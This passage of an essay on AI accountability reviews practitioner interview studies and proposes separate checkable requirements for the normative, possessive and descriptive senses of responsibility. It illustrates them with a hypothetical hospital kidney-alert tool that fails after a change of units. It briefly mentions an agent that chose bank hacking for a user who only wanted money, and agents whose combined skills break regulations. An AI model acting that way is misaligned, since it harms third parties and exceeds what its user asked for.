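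P11's remark is harder to classify. Lu and colleagues use it to show that responsibility has a time dimension, which suggests a question about how long a duty lasts. Sanderson and colleagues use it as an example of developers disclaiming accountability because they can't control how people use their technology. The remark supports both readings, so the sense we assign to it depends partly on who classifies it.

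P11 is partly right about developers' duty. They cannot ensure that a client's system will still work in ten years, because the client may have changed its data and equipment. But P11 added that "we shouldn't really care about it", which doesn't follow. Another participant, P18, pointed out that a model built on ten-year-old data no longer represents the current risks of a disease and should at least be recalibrated. Developers can therefore foresee that some models will go out of date, and can tell the client when to have them checked. If they don't and an outdated model harms a patient, they will have to answer for failing to warn the client, even though they no longer controlled the model.

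Sanderson and colleagues found no consensus on who is accountable for the outcomes of decisions based on an AI system's recommendations. Besides P11 and P12, they cite P13, who argued that this accountability doesn't apply to projects still in research and development. That seems reasonable while nobody relies on the results. But P14's Indigenous partners expected benefits during the project, including digital skills, so the team could have let them down without ever releasing a system.

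### Aims from above, outcomes below

Orr and Davis (2020), in *Attributions of ethical responsibility by Artificial Intelligence practitioners*, also interviewed 21 people in Australia, in a separate study they finished before the CSIRO interviews began. They recruited seven each from private companies, the public sector and universities. The participants' projects ranged from government chatbots to autonomous weapons.

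These practitioners said they stood between people with more power and people with less technical knowledge. Legislators, employers and clients decided what a system was for, and the practitioners decided how to build it. In one participant's words, there is always someone "telling you what to do, not how to do it". The practitioners accepted possessive responsibility for how the system was built, partly because nobody else understood that work well enough to take responsibility for it. Some doubted that they did it well. One public-sector participant admitted that they often made trade-offs naively and failed to understand what these meant for other people.

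The engineers left the duty to choose decent aims to clients and the law, and passed much of the responsibility in the descriptive sense to users and the machines themselves. One engineer compared a technology provider to a gun maker who has only done a job. Orr and Davis conclude that, given this pattern, there is no simple way to decide who is to blame when a system goes wrong.

One of Orr and Davis's examples suggests that practitioners accept more than this. A participant imagined an AI system making a fatal medical error, and rehearsed explaining that the developers had done a safety analysis but missed the fault because the system was so complicated, not because they were negligent. Orr and Davis present this as attributing responsibility to the machine. It could equally be an excuse in Baum and colleagues' sense, from someone who accepts having to explain the death but denies deserving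 blame for it.

The normative sense appears too. One participant called their employer a "highly, highly ethical company" whose motto guided its work, but couldn't remember what all the letters in the motto stood for.

Developers made similar claims about users in an earlier industry study, *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019). They wanted to prevent harm but ultimately assigned the main responsibility to users, and tended to see their own responsibility in terms of finances, customer relations and the law. One respondent, who worked on healthcare AI, felt personally and directly responsible for the well-being of some users. Perhaps engineers accept more responsibility when they can picture the person they might hurt.

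### Software that passes through many hands

For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 AI engineers, all but one of them men, from companies, universities and open-source projects in North America, Asia, Europe and Africa. The journal *Big Data & Society* published the study in 2023.

Engineers usually build large systems from modules, pieces of software that others can use without knowing how they work inside. A camera system that detects intruders at a power plant might begin as academic research, become a free pretrained model, and then pass to a contractor who adapts it to the plant's equipment. Widder and Nafus's participants thought that people gain control over a system's effects as it gets closer to a particular use, so those at the start of the chain felt least responsible for harm. One compared his work to making the equipment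 that makes the pipe that somebody else turns into a gun barrel.

An engineer in the middle of the chain had assembled a machine-translation demonstration from existing parts. He did not take full responsibility for the open-source framework he had used, because he hadn't built it. He thought "final responsibility lies at the client's side". He said people looking at such demonstrations cared more about performance figures than about the meaning of the translation. He expected the next engineer to know about bias and deal with it.

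The doctor whose Georgian patient took a fourfold overdose would be at the end of a chain like this. If everyone before her reasons as this engineer did, the duty to check the meaning passes to her, and she can't read Georgian. But the engineers could have tested dosage instructions with Georgian speakers before she used the system.

Even people near the end of the chain passed responsibility on to others. A technical lead whose company made virtual-reality software for defence clients said that the company vetted its customers. But he was glad that programme managers dealt with users, because this let him "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects".

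Widder and Nafus's participants mostly accepted possessive responsibility for their own modules, but they often passed on to suppliers or customers the duty to anticipate wider harms and answer for them. They treated ethics paperwork similarly. One had no time set aside for responsible AI, another said that completing an ethics assessment was "not my role", and a third reported that a contractor had written the team's first model card, a document describing a model's uses and limits.

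The engineers also knew that the normative sense had commercial value. One thought that talking about ethical and responsible AI "could only help you" make a first sale. Another wondered whether senior executives were using "ethical AI" as a buzzword. These remarks from inside companies give a little support to Tollon and Vallor's account of the label's appeal, although they come from engineers and not from the executives who adopted the label.

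Some participants had more control than the talk of pipes and gun barrels suggests. One team removed parts of its software that would have made it easy to turn face detection, which finds a face in a picture, into face recognition, which identifies whose face it is. A determined customer could still train a recognition model, but would have to do more of the work. A client asked another team to track the movements of garment workers, who were at work from six in the morning until nine at night. The engineers gave the project low priority until the client withdrew.

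Outside his job, one engineer also found it hard to disown the consequences of his work. When others asked whether his AI work was getting people killed by drones, he wondered how far he was involved, but felt he could not deny that militaries used AI in this way. Widder and Nafus conclude that developers can see harm perfectly well once they step out of their role as software engineers. If so, developers disown responsibility on the job more because of how companies divide up the work than because of any lack of conscience.

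*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) cites this study for the idea that people take responsibility only for the components they directly control. *No One to Blame* (2026) argues that when many roles share responsibility, it can become so diluted that nobody can identify a single person who must answer. Kiener would reply that several people then owe an answer, but a long chain of suppliers makes them much harder to find.

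### What managers say

Interviews with a few dozen people can't show how common these views are. For *Understanding Ethical Practices in AI* (2025), Baldwin, Ghanavati and Wörsdörfer surveyed 414 people in 43 countries in August and September 2024. About three-quarters of them had experience developing AI. The researchers asked 61 managers who was responsible for making sure their company followed AI ethics principles, and let them choose more than one answer.

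| Responsible party | Managers who chose it |
|---|---|
| AI development team | 39 |
| Upper management | 39 |
| AI ethics committee | 26 |
| Internal legal and compliance team | 26 |

This question concerns the possessive sense. The managers kept the duty inside the company but spread it widely, choosing just over two parties each on average. Customers and users do not appear among the answers, so the results can't show how many managers would have passed some of the duty to them. One manager wrote separately that the company builds what the client requires and "we cannot control the end usage". The question also didn't cover who must answer for it if the company breaks its principles, which belongs to the descriptive sense.

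Developers may see the matter differently. Baldwin and colleagues cite Pant and colleagues, who reviewed 38 papers and found that many practitioners were uncertain who was responsible for moral failures and that developers shifted accountability to users or upper management. The managers in the survey chose the development team as often as they chose upper management. In a company where both attitudes are common, developers and managers could each reasonably believe that the other group is dealing with the problem.

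The survey also gives a more hopeful picture than Finding 6. Of 34 requirements analysts and product managers, 19 said they always or often included ethics principles in their requirements documents, and only eight said they rarely or never did. However, a document that states "the system will be fair" includes a principle without giving anyone a way to check it. Respondents may also exaggerate their good habits. One AI researcher admitted to lying in the ethics statements of research papers and repeating the same two sentences about the work posing no risk.

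Giving a technical team more ethical duties can create new problems. In *Why do we do this?*, Rattay, Vakkuri and colleagues (2025) observed a technical team introducing an ethics toolkit in a major European city. The toolkit made difficult moral situations more visible, but it also left people less sure who was responsible for what and who could decide. Team members became anxious and frustrated. Rattay and colleagues call this "moral stress", a term from psychology for distress at not knowing whether one can meet one's moral obligations. An engineer who says that ethics is someone else's job may be avoiding work, but may also have noticed that they would have no authority to change anything.

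### Engineers who build agents

The CSIRO interviews and the studies by Orr and Davis and by Widder and Nafus all predate today's AI agents. For *From Values to Frameworks*, Roberts and Zarrin (2026) interviewed 11 people who develop, market or sell agents, and asked them to reason through invented cases in manufacturing. Roberts and Zarrin sorted the answers into customer-centric, design-centric and ethics-centric approaches. Most participants favoured one approach but sometimes used another. With so few people, the study can illustrate these attitudes but can't show how common each one is.

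People taking the customer-centric approach accepted a duty to supply a lawful, trustworthy tool and left its use to the customer. A software engineer said, "You can't put any type of responsibility on the tool", and asked whether OneNote, a note-taking program, would be at fault if someone used it to map a robbery. Porter and colleagues would agree that the tool has no duties and deserves no blame. But the engineer considered only the tool and its user, not the people who made the tool.

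The comparison also works less well for agents. In Carro and Lagnado's bank-hacking case, the AI system chose a crime for a user who only wanted money, which OneNote would never do. A customer can't easily answer for a method that she neither chose nor knew about. The developer, who decided what the agent could do without asking, has more to explain.

Those who took the ethics-centric approach accepted duties beyond the law and the customer's wishes. An applied scientist wanted to hold AI to a higher standard than human intelligence, and a product manager pointed out that something can be wrong without being illegal.

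The design-centric approach lies between these two. Its supporters accepted a duty to build in safeguards but shared responsibility with the customer, and one engineer insisted that a human must make the final decision. That is feasible if an agent recommends one new supplier a month. But if a customer had to approve dozens of messages an hour, her duty would be as hard to fulfil as the drone pilot's. The developer would have to set the limits on what the agent can do without approval so that the customer has few enough decisions to consider each one.

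## Writing requirements that keep the senses apart

A customer who wants a developer to limit what an agent can do without approval has to write the limit in a form that somebody can later check. "The agent must act responsibly" is too vague to check, and CSIRO's interviewees mostly worked with aims of that kind. Making such aims more precise may not be enough, because a company can write a requirement that is precise in one sense of "responsible" while the people who need its protection are counting on another.

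### The argument for separate requirements

The reasoning has five steps:

1. People can hold a developer or deployer to a requirement only if someone can check whether they have met it.
2. Each sense needs a different check. For the normative sense, an inspector tests how the system behaves. For the possessive sense, she looks for someone who has the duty and the authority, time and money to fulfil it. For the descriptive sense, she picks a particular outcome and finds out whether anyone can explain it to the people entitled to ask.
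3. A system and the organisation using it can pass one of these checks and fail another.
4. If a requirement demands only that AI be "responsible", two competent inspectors can therefore reach opposite verdicts, and a company can choose the check it expects to pass.
5. So anyone who writes such a requirement should decide which senses they intend and write a separate requirement for each.

Neither Tigard nor the CSIRO study states this argument in full. Tigard distinguishes the senses but does not discuss how to verify requirements. *Software Engineering for Responsible AI* contains the complaint that teams did not write verifiable requirements and then lists Tigard's senses, but Lu and colleagues do not conclude that each sense needs its own check.

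The first step is open to challenge, because some worthwhile aims are hard to check. A hospital may want its software to treat dying patients with dignity, and no test will measure that well. Lu and colleagues accept that verifiable requirements are hard to write for some "intangible" ethical matters. The hospital should keep the aim, but it should not let a supplier claim to have met it as if it were a verifiable requirement.

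The second step also needs a qualification, because nobody can be responsible in the descriptive sense for something that has not happened yet. A requirement written in advance can only demand that someone be ready to answer. Strictly speaking, that is another duty, but it deserves separate treatment because only a rehearsal on a real case can show that the person is able to answer. An organisational chart can show only who has the duty to do so.

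### Australia's accountability principle

CSIRO's participants read the Australian Government's *Australia’s AI Ethics Principles* (2019) before their interviews. Its accountability principle is a single sentence that shifts from one sense of responsibility to another. It begins with "those responsible for the different phases of the AI system lifecycle", meaning people in charge of work such as design or testing. It then requires them to be "accountable for the outcomes", which concerns what has already happened.

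| Words in the principle | Closest sense | What an inspector could check |
|---|---|---|
| "Those responsible for the different phases" | Possessive | Whether each phase has someone in charge |
| "identifiable" | Needed for both duties and answers | Whether an outsider can find out who these people are |
| "accountable for the outcomes" | Descriptive | Whether someone can explain a given outcome to those it affected |
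| "human oversight of AI systems should be enabled" | Possessive | Whether anyone has the task, time and authority to oversee the system |

The change from phases to outcomes causes trouble because one outcome can depend on every phase. Suppose one team collects the data for a medical tool, another trains the model and a third installs it. If the tool harms a patient, it is unclear whether each team must answer for the whole outcome or only for its own part. A company could satisfy the first half of the principle by naming one person for each phase, and each of them could still truthfully tell the patient that their own phase had gone to plan.

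The government's explanatory notes introduce further changes. One sentence refers to whoever is "accountable for the decision", but a decision is neither a phase nor an outcome. Another makes certain AI systems themselves "accountable to external review", though the rest of that sentence is about giving information to independent oversight bodies, which the people who run the system would have to do.

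An earlier draft made people accountable for an algorithm's impacts "even if the impacts are unintended". The digital-rights group Access Now commended this as a strong stance, but the final version omits the phrase. Whether the government should have kept it depends on what "accountable" means. If it means having to answer for the impacts, the phrase is fair, because even a careful lorry driver who accidentally kills a child may owe the parents an answer. If it means being to blame, the phrase would sometimes condemn people who had done nothing wrong.

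The principle would be easier to check if the government divided it up:

- The developer and deployer must each name the person in charge of every phase they carry out, and state what that person must do.
- The deployer must name someone who oversees the system in use and can stop it.
- If the system harms someone, the deployer must explain what happened by a fixed date, and the developer must supply any information the deployer needs for this.

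None of these requires the system to work well, but neither did the original, since reliability and fairness have principles of their own.

The Australian Government has since moved in this direction. Its *Guidance for AI adoption* (2025), which succeeds the principles, opens with a practice called "Decide who is accountable". Under this practice, organisations should record who is accountable for testing, for oversight of each system and for handling complaints and requests for redress. They should also define each person's authority and give them the resources they need. Nearly all of these are duties, despite the practice's name. An organisation could do all of this and still have nobody who could explain to a rejected loan applicant what had happened in her case.

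A shorter version of the Australian Government's *Guidance for AI adoption* advises organisations to establish who is responsible for each part of the supply chain, so that they know "who to talk to" when something goes wrong. This is sensible, but the person in charge of one part may be unable to explain a failure that arose between two parts.

Government agencies have more specific instructions. *9. Accountability*, a pilot form from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), starts from the accountability principle but asks agencies to name one person for the use of the system's results, one for monitoring its performance and one for data governance. The DTA recommends that, where feasible, no one person hold all three roles. The form turns a principle about outcomes into a set of duties, and an official can complete it without considering who would answer to a member of the public.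 According to DTA (2025), a policy that took effect on 15 December 2025 also requires agencies to assign an accountable officer to each use of AI it covers and to record that use in an internal register.

### Three sets of requirements for a hospital tool

Suppose a hospital buys a tool that checks inpatients' blood results every hour and flags patients at high risk of kidney failure within 48 hours, so that a doctor can examine them. The first draft of the contract requires "responsible use of a responsible tool". The hospital's lawyers replace this phrase with three sets of requirements. The figures are invented, and a real hospital would need to agree on its own with its doctors and patients.

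The first set covers how the tool behaves:

- In a test on past records from several hospitals, the tool must flag at least 90% of the patients who went on to develop kidney failure.
- At least one flag in five must be correct. Without this rule, a tool that flagged everybody would pass.
- The share of cases it misses must not differ by more than three percentage points between men and women, or between patients under 65 and older ones. Each group in the test must include at least 2,000 cases.
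- Once in use, the tool must flag at least 90% of cases in each quarter.

The minimum of 2,000 cases may look excessive, but a small test would often give the wrong result. Suppose the tool really misses 10% of cases among both men and women. If the test includes 200 cases of each, the standard error of the difference between the two measured rates is

√(2 × 0.1 × 0.9 / 200) = 0.03

or three percentage points. A tool that treats men and women equally well would then exceed the permitted gap by chance about one time in three. With 2,000 cases of each, the standard error falls below one point, and this would happen less than once in 500 tests.

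The second set assigns duties:

- Dr Rao, a kidney specialist, monitors the tool and has four hours a week to do it. A named deputy takes over when she is away.
- Each weekday, she compares the previous day's number of flags with the average for the past four weeks. If it has fallen by half or more, she must investigate by the end of the next working day.
- She can suspend the tool without anyone's permission. Doctors on the wards then check every kidney result themselves.
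- The laboratory manager must tell Dr Rao at least 14 days before changing any equipment, test or unit of measurement.

The third set prepares the hospital to answer for particular cases:

- For each patient, the hospital logs the values the tool received, their units, the resulting score and the versions of the model, code, data and settings. Nobody can alter the log, and the hospital keeps it for ten years.
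- If a patient or relative asks why the tool did or did not raise an alert, the hospital's patient-safety lead must explain in writing within 30 days and offer to meet them.
- The developer must answer the patient-safety lead's questions within ten days.

An inspector can check the first set with test results. To check the second, the inspector can look at Dr Rao's timetable and ask her to suspend the tool during a drill. To check the third, the inspector can choose ten past patients at random and ask the patient-safety lead to explain what the tool did in each case.

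### The laboratory changes its units

The laboratory starts using a new analyser. It reports creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail, in milligrams per decilitre instead of micromoles per litre. One milligram per decilitre equals about 88 micromoles per litre.

That evening, a 71-year-old patient called Mr Novak has a level of 300 micromoles per litre, far above normal. The analyser correctly reports this as 3.4 milligrams per decilitre. But the tool still treats every figure as micromoles per litre, so it registers 3.4 as extremely low and raises no alert. By the time a doctor notices on Wednesday, Mr Novak's kidneys have failed, and he dies the following week.

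Meeting the first set of requirements shows that the tool generally works well. It passed the test before the hospital installed it. In the quarter of Mr Novak's death, it flagged none of the nine cases that arose on that Monday and Tuesday, but 363 of the 391 that arose on other days. That is 363 of 400, or just under 91%, so it passed for the quarter too. The hospital could truthfully tell Mr Novak's family that the tool had met its target, but this would not explain why it had failed him.

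The second set shows who had to do what. On Tuesday, Dr Rao saw that Monday's flags had fallen from the usual 20 to six. On Wednesday morning she traced the problem to the new units and suspended the tool, so she fulfilled her duty. The laboratory manager failed in her own duty because she had not warned Dr Rao about the new analyser. But the manager had started the job only a month earlier. If nobody had told her about the rule, she may have an excuse, and whoever should have briefed her should explain why they didn't.

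The duties were also inadequate. Dr Rao met her deadline, but it was too late for Mr Novak, and nobody had a duty to make the tool reject figures in the wrong units. The managers who approved the deadline and the developer who designed the tool will have to answer for those choices, even though none of them broke a rule in the contract.

The third set lets the hospital explain Mr Novak's case. The log contains the figure 3.4, its unit and a risk score of 4%, well below the 30% needed for an alert. When the developer reruns the same version of the tool with a creatinine level of 300, the score is 62%. The patient-safety lead can therefore tell the family that the tool would have raised an alert if it had received the figure in the expected units. The log cannot show whether an earlier alert would have saved him. A kidney specialist would have to judge that, and a court might have to decide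 whether the hospital or the developer is liable.

If the hospital had adopted only the first set, it could have given the family little more than a percentage. With only the second, it would have known whose duties to examine but might have had no record of what the tool received. With only the third, it could have given the family a prompt and accurate explanation, but might have had to tell them that nobody was monitoring the tool.

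### Design patterns

Lu and colleagues collect reusable solutions to common design problems, called "patterns", and list the benefits and drawbacks of each. Several of these patterns would have helped the hospital.

| Pattern or mechanism | What it involves | Sense it mainly serves | Use in the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiable ethical requirements | Stating how to verify each requirement, asking "what if?" and setting a "scope of responsibility" | Any of the three | Replacing "responsible use of a responsible tool" |
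| Role-based accountability | Recording who has which role | Possessive | Naming Dr Rao and the laboratory manager |
| Decision mode switcher | Letting people override or switch off the system's decisions | Possessive | Giving Dr Rao the means to suspend the tool |
| Continuous validator | Checking for mismatched data while the system runs | Normative | Catching implausible creatinine levels on Monday |
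| Audit black box | Keeping records for later investigation | Descriptive | Showing what the tool received for Mr Novak |

The "scope of responsibility" is the natural place for an engineer to record which sense a requirement uses, along with who is responsible, for what, to whom and until when. Lu and colleagues do not say what the scope should contain, but they use the same phrase as a heading for their findings about the meanings of "responsible" and how long responsibility lasts.

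Their patterns also include co-versioning, which means recording the versions of the data, model, code and settings together. Most interviewees already used ordinary software to track changes to their code. But neither the tool's code nor its model changed on the Monday in question, so an investigator with only records of the code and model would have missed the explanation, which was in the data. One participant, P2, wanted a log that nobody could tamper with "after things went wrong", when people have most reason to change it.

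A continuous validator might have prevented the death by rejecting the first impossible figure. *Towards Implementing Responsible AI* (Sanderson, Lu and colleagues, 2022), another paper on the same interviews, describes the usual approach to risk assessment as "do-once-and-forget". According to DTA's *AI use case impact assessment*, Australian agencies must review any deployed AI use that falls within the government's policy at least every 12 months. A yearly review could show whether the hospital still gives Dr Rao her four hours, but it would come too late to catch a change of units.

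These patterns have drawbacks. Lu and colleagues note that an audit black box can slow a system down and takes extra work to build. An off switch for the AI is only as useful as whatever replaces the AI, so Dr Rao's power to suspend the tool would do little good if the wards had too few doctors to read the results. Such logs also contain health records, and Kun points out that disclosing information for accountability can conflict with privacy. The family should receive Mr Novak's record, but not those of the other eight patients.

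### RACI tables and published standards

Project managers often assign work with a RACI table, named after the words responsible, accountable, consulted and informed. R marks whoever does the work. A marks the one person who has the final say and must make sure that it gets done. C marks people to ask beforehand, and I marks people to tell. Part of the hospital's table might look like this:

| Task | Dr Rao | Laboratory manager | Patient-safety lead | Developer |
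|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the daily number of flags | R, A | C | I | I |
| Announce a change of units | I | R, A | I | C |
| Suspend the tool | R, A | I | I | I |
| Explain a missed alert to the patient or family | C | C | R, A | C |

The table makes handovers easy to see. The "I" under Dr Rao's name in the second row stands for the message that the laboratory manager never sent. But the letters can confuse anyone who has read about AI ethics, because both R and A concern duties. In a RACI table, "accountable" does not mean that a forum can question someone and impose consequences. The table also has no column for authority or time, so a manager could give Dr Rao an A without giving her any time for the work. It covers answers to patients only if somebody thinks to add the fourth row.

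The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 2023, recommends that organisations document roles and lines of communication, measure performance and fairness, assign responsibility for deactivating systems that no longer work as intended, and tell affected communities about incidents. The international management standard ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) requires top management to assign responsibilities and authority. Its annex lists controls on event logs, staff concerns, incident communication and the division of responsibilities among suppliers and customers. An organisation may leave out a control if it can justify the omission.

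Both documents touch on all three senses, but neither sets a figure such as 90% or a deadline such as 30 days. This is reasonable, since they have to suit banks as well as hospitals. It also means that Mr Novak's family could learn from an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate that the hospital had a process for choosing its requirements, but not whether those requirements were good.

### Provenance for AI agents

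Logs are harder to interpret when an agent combines a model from one company with tools from several others. In *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe an agent whose "skills" each pass a safety review but break regulations when combined. They want developers to build in "provenance", a record from which someone can work out how each party contributed to a harm. They also want each party to write a "responsibility envelope" before deployment that sets out its obligations to those who will rely on its work and the limits within which it will intervene.

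They define a party's causal contribution as

κ = Pr(harm | what happened) − Pr(harm | the same events without that party's relevant decisions)

Each party that could reasonably have foreseen the harm receives a share of responsibility in proportion to κ, and the others receive none. Any remainder goes to the institutions that had the authority and capacity to close the gap but did not, so that all the shares add up to 1.

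If the missed alert in Mr Novak's case was certain to happen given both the laboratory manager's silence and the tool's lack of a unit check, and either a warning or a check would certainly have prevented it, then the laboratory and the developer each have a κ of 1. If both could have foreseen this kind of mistake and nothing is left over for institutions, each has a share of 1/2.

The formula gives a stranger result for the three police marksmen who shot the barrister in London. Each has a κ of about 0, and nearly all the responsibility falls on institutions. The but-for test likewise fails to identify any of the three as a cause. An agent that leaked a patient's records through two faulty tools at once would raise the same problem. The shares also work better for compensation than for explanations, since the laboratory and the developer each owe Mr Novak's family a full explanation.

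Hu and colleagues tested whether software could detect trouble while an agent was still working, and their monitors did much better than chance on four benchmarks. On WebArena, a set of web-browsing tasks, one monitor sorted an agent's behaviour into recognisable states. A poorly aimed search had a risk score of 0.51 and typically appeared a quarter of the way through a task, while a search suited to the task scored 0.04. A person watching these scores could step in before the agent did something irreversible.

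However, the scores measured the risk of failing a task, not the risk of harming someone. Hu and colleagues then attribute the poor search to a tool developer who had not specified where the agent should look. The monitor's output did not establish this attribution, which follows only if the developer had a duty to set such limits. Hu and colleagues accept that people must decide questions of obligation and foreseeability themselves. Provenance can supply much of the evidence about causes, but the duties must come from another source, such as the responsibility envelopes.

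### Named people as scapegoats

Naming people makes them easier to blame. If the hospital's press office wants someone to blame for Mr Novak's death, it can find Dr Rao's name in the contract. A manager could even choose a monitor to take the blame, and might pick someone junior who won't argue.

But leaving names out of the contract would not protect staff. Mr Novak's ward doctor could see the laboratory's report, which gave the figure of 3.4 with its correct unit. Without a list of duties, she would probably be the easiest person to blame, because she was the last one who could have noticed the error. A rule meant to keep people in control could make this worse. P18, one of CSIRO's interviewees, described a real clinical tool that let doctors refer patients for review even if the tool had not flagged them. This is a good safeguard, but a hospital could use it to argue that any doctor who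 did not refer a patient was at fault.

The second set of requirements gives both doctors some protection. Dr Rao can show that she investigated on time, and the ward doctor can show that reading every result was her job only while the tool was suspended. The hospital could still fairly ask whether the ward doctor should have noticed anyway, but it would have to argue that she should have rather than assume it.

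This protection depends on whether the duties were reasonable. Porter and colleagues offer their four criteria for a well-assigned duty partly to expose cases where an organisation has overloaded some people with responsibility or let others evade it. The hospital's requirements meet the criteria only if Dr Rao really gets her four hours and can suspend the tool without harming her career. An inspector could ask whether she has ever suspended it over a false alarm, and how her managers reacted. The DTA's advice to divide the roles among senior and qualified people also makes it harder to turn one person into a moral crumple zone.

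Managers need duties too. The hospital should name whoever approved Dr Rao's hours and deadlines, since those decisions limited what she could do for Mr Novak.

### Blame and learning

People who fear blame may hide what went wrong. The laboratory manager, for example, might delete an awkward email instead of explaining that nobody had told her about the rule. In *Varieties of responsibility*, Van de Poel and Sand (2018) discuss how holding innovators responsible for a product's failures makes them less willing to learn about its defects and to take responsibility for improving it.

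Health services have gone furthest in separating learning from blame. NHS England's *Patient safety incident investigation* (2022) advises against using the word "cause", citing both its association with blame and philosophers' disagreements about what a cause is. Investigators should try to understand why a decision made sense to the people involved, using only what those people knew at the time. They should also avoid ranking the factors that contributed to an incident, since readers may take a ranking as a measure of blame. An investigator who followed this advice could not use Hu and colleagues' shares of responsibility.

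Yet the guide keeps the idea of a cause while dropping the word. It defines a hazard as "contributory" if the incident would probably not have happened without it, which is very close to the legal but-for test. This seems a reasonable compromise, because the laboratory manager may speak more freely about a "contributory factor" and the hospital still learns that it should brief new managers.

Van de Poel and Sand think the conflict between learning and responsibility can be overcome, because blame, liability, answerability, obligation and virtue serve different purposes that need not contradict each other. For responsible innovation, they give most weight to answerability, virtue and people's willingness to take responsibility. The hospital's third set of requirements fits this approach because it requires the patient-safety lead to explain what happened, but not to name anyone who deserves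 blame.

The two purposes are still hard to combine in practice. If Mr Novak had died in England, a coroner might have investigated. Viggers (2026), in *Newsletter guidance for healthcare providers on PSIRF and inquests*, explains that the NHS's current approach to incidents, the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework (PSIRF), deliberately avoids apportioning blame or identifying a cause of death. Coroners, however, must establish how the person died. NHS England has met the Chief Coroner and confirmed that coroners should no longer expect the old reports, which looked for a root cause. In HSSIB's *Investigating under the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework*, England's health safety investigators explain that they still wanted more clarity about how the new investigations fit with inquests.

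A hospital could run two inquiries that share the tool's log and the list of duties. One would interview staff to find out what to change, and the other would answer the family. Some conflict would remain, because only the laboratory manager can explain why she did not warn Dr Rao, and the family may reasonably want to know. The hospital should therefore tell staff in advance how it will use their statements, and promise not to punish people who promptly report an honest mistake.

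Blame is only one reason staff don't report incidents. *How were patient safety incidents responded to*, a review of 19 articles about the NHS before the new framework, found that a lack of time and a lack of feedback also discouraged reporting. A duty to explain what has changed could help with the feedback, provided the hospital sends its explanations to staff as well as to families.

### Whether the paperwork changes anything

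The hospital might do all this without saving anyone, because it could fill in its tables, store its logs and keep running the tool much as before.

For years, NHS staff investigated incidents by root cause analysis, a method meant to look beyond individual fault to the wider system. In practice, it led people to look for a simple chain of cause and effect. According to NHS England's *Guide to responding proportionately to patient safety incidents* (2022), which cites a 2016 article by Peerally and colleagues, the method "consistently failed to deliver benefits of the scale and quality needed". Staff wrote many careful reports, but patient safety did not improve as much as the NHS had hoped.

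Companies that use AI also endorse good practice more often than they adopt it. The Australian Government's guidance cites a 2025 survey in which 78% of respondents agreed with statements about ethical AI, but only 29% had put the relevant practices in place. This gap suggests that a signed statement is weak evidence of what a company does. The survey did not measure whether the 29% caused less harm than the others.

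Hu and colleagues address the related complaint that provenance records would slow down useful systems and favour rich companies. They reply that a lack of trust is already holding AI agents back and that good records would help build it. Their main evidence is an analogy with self-driving cars, where they think a lack of public trust limits adoption more than the technology does. Even if they are right about trust, excellent records might lead people to trust an agent that was no safer than before.

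A record of a fall in the number of flags is more likely to make a difference than a policy document in a shared folder, which obliges nobody to act. When the number falls, Dr Rao must act by a certain time, and she has the power to suspend the tool. Kun adds a stage that he thinks discussions of accountability usually leave out, which is updating the system after a forum has reached its judgment. The hospital could add a rule that the developer must install and test a unit check before Dr Rao switches the tool back on.

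A group of hospitals could test the requirements by introducing them at different sites in a random order. They could compare how many alerts the tools missed, how long it took someone to suspend a faulty tool and how long families waited for an explanation. If none of these improved, the hospitals could drop the requirements, and Dr Rao and her counterparts could spend their four hours a week on patients again.
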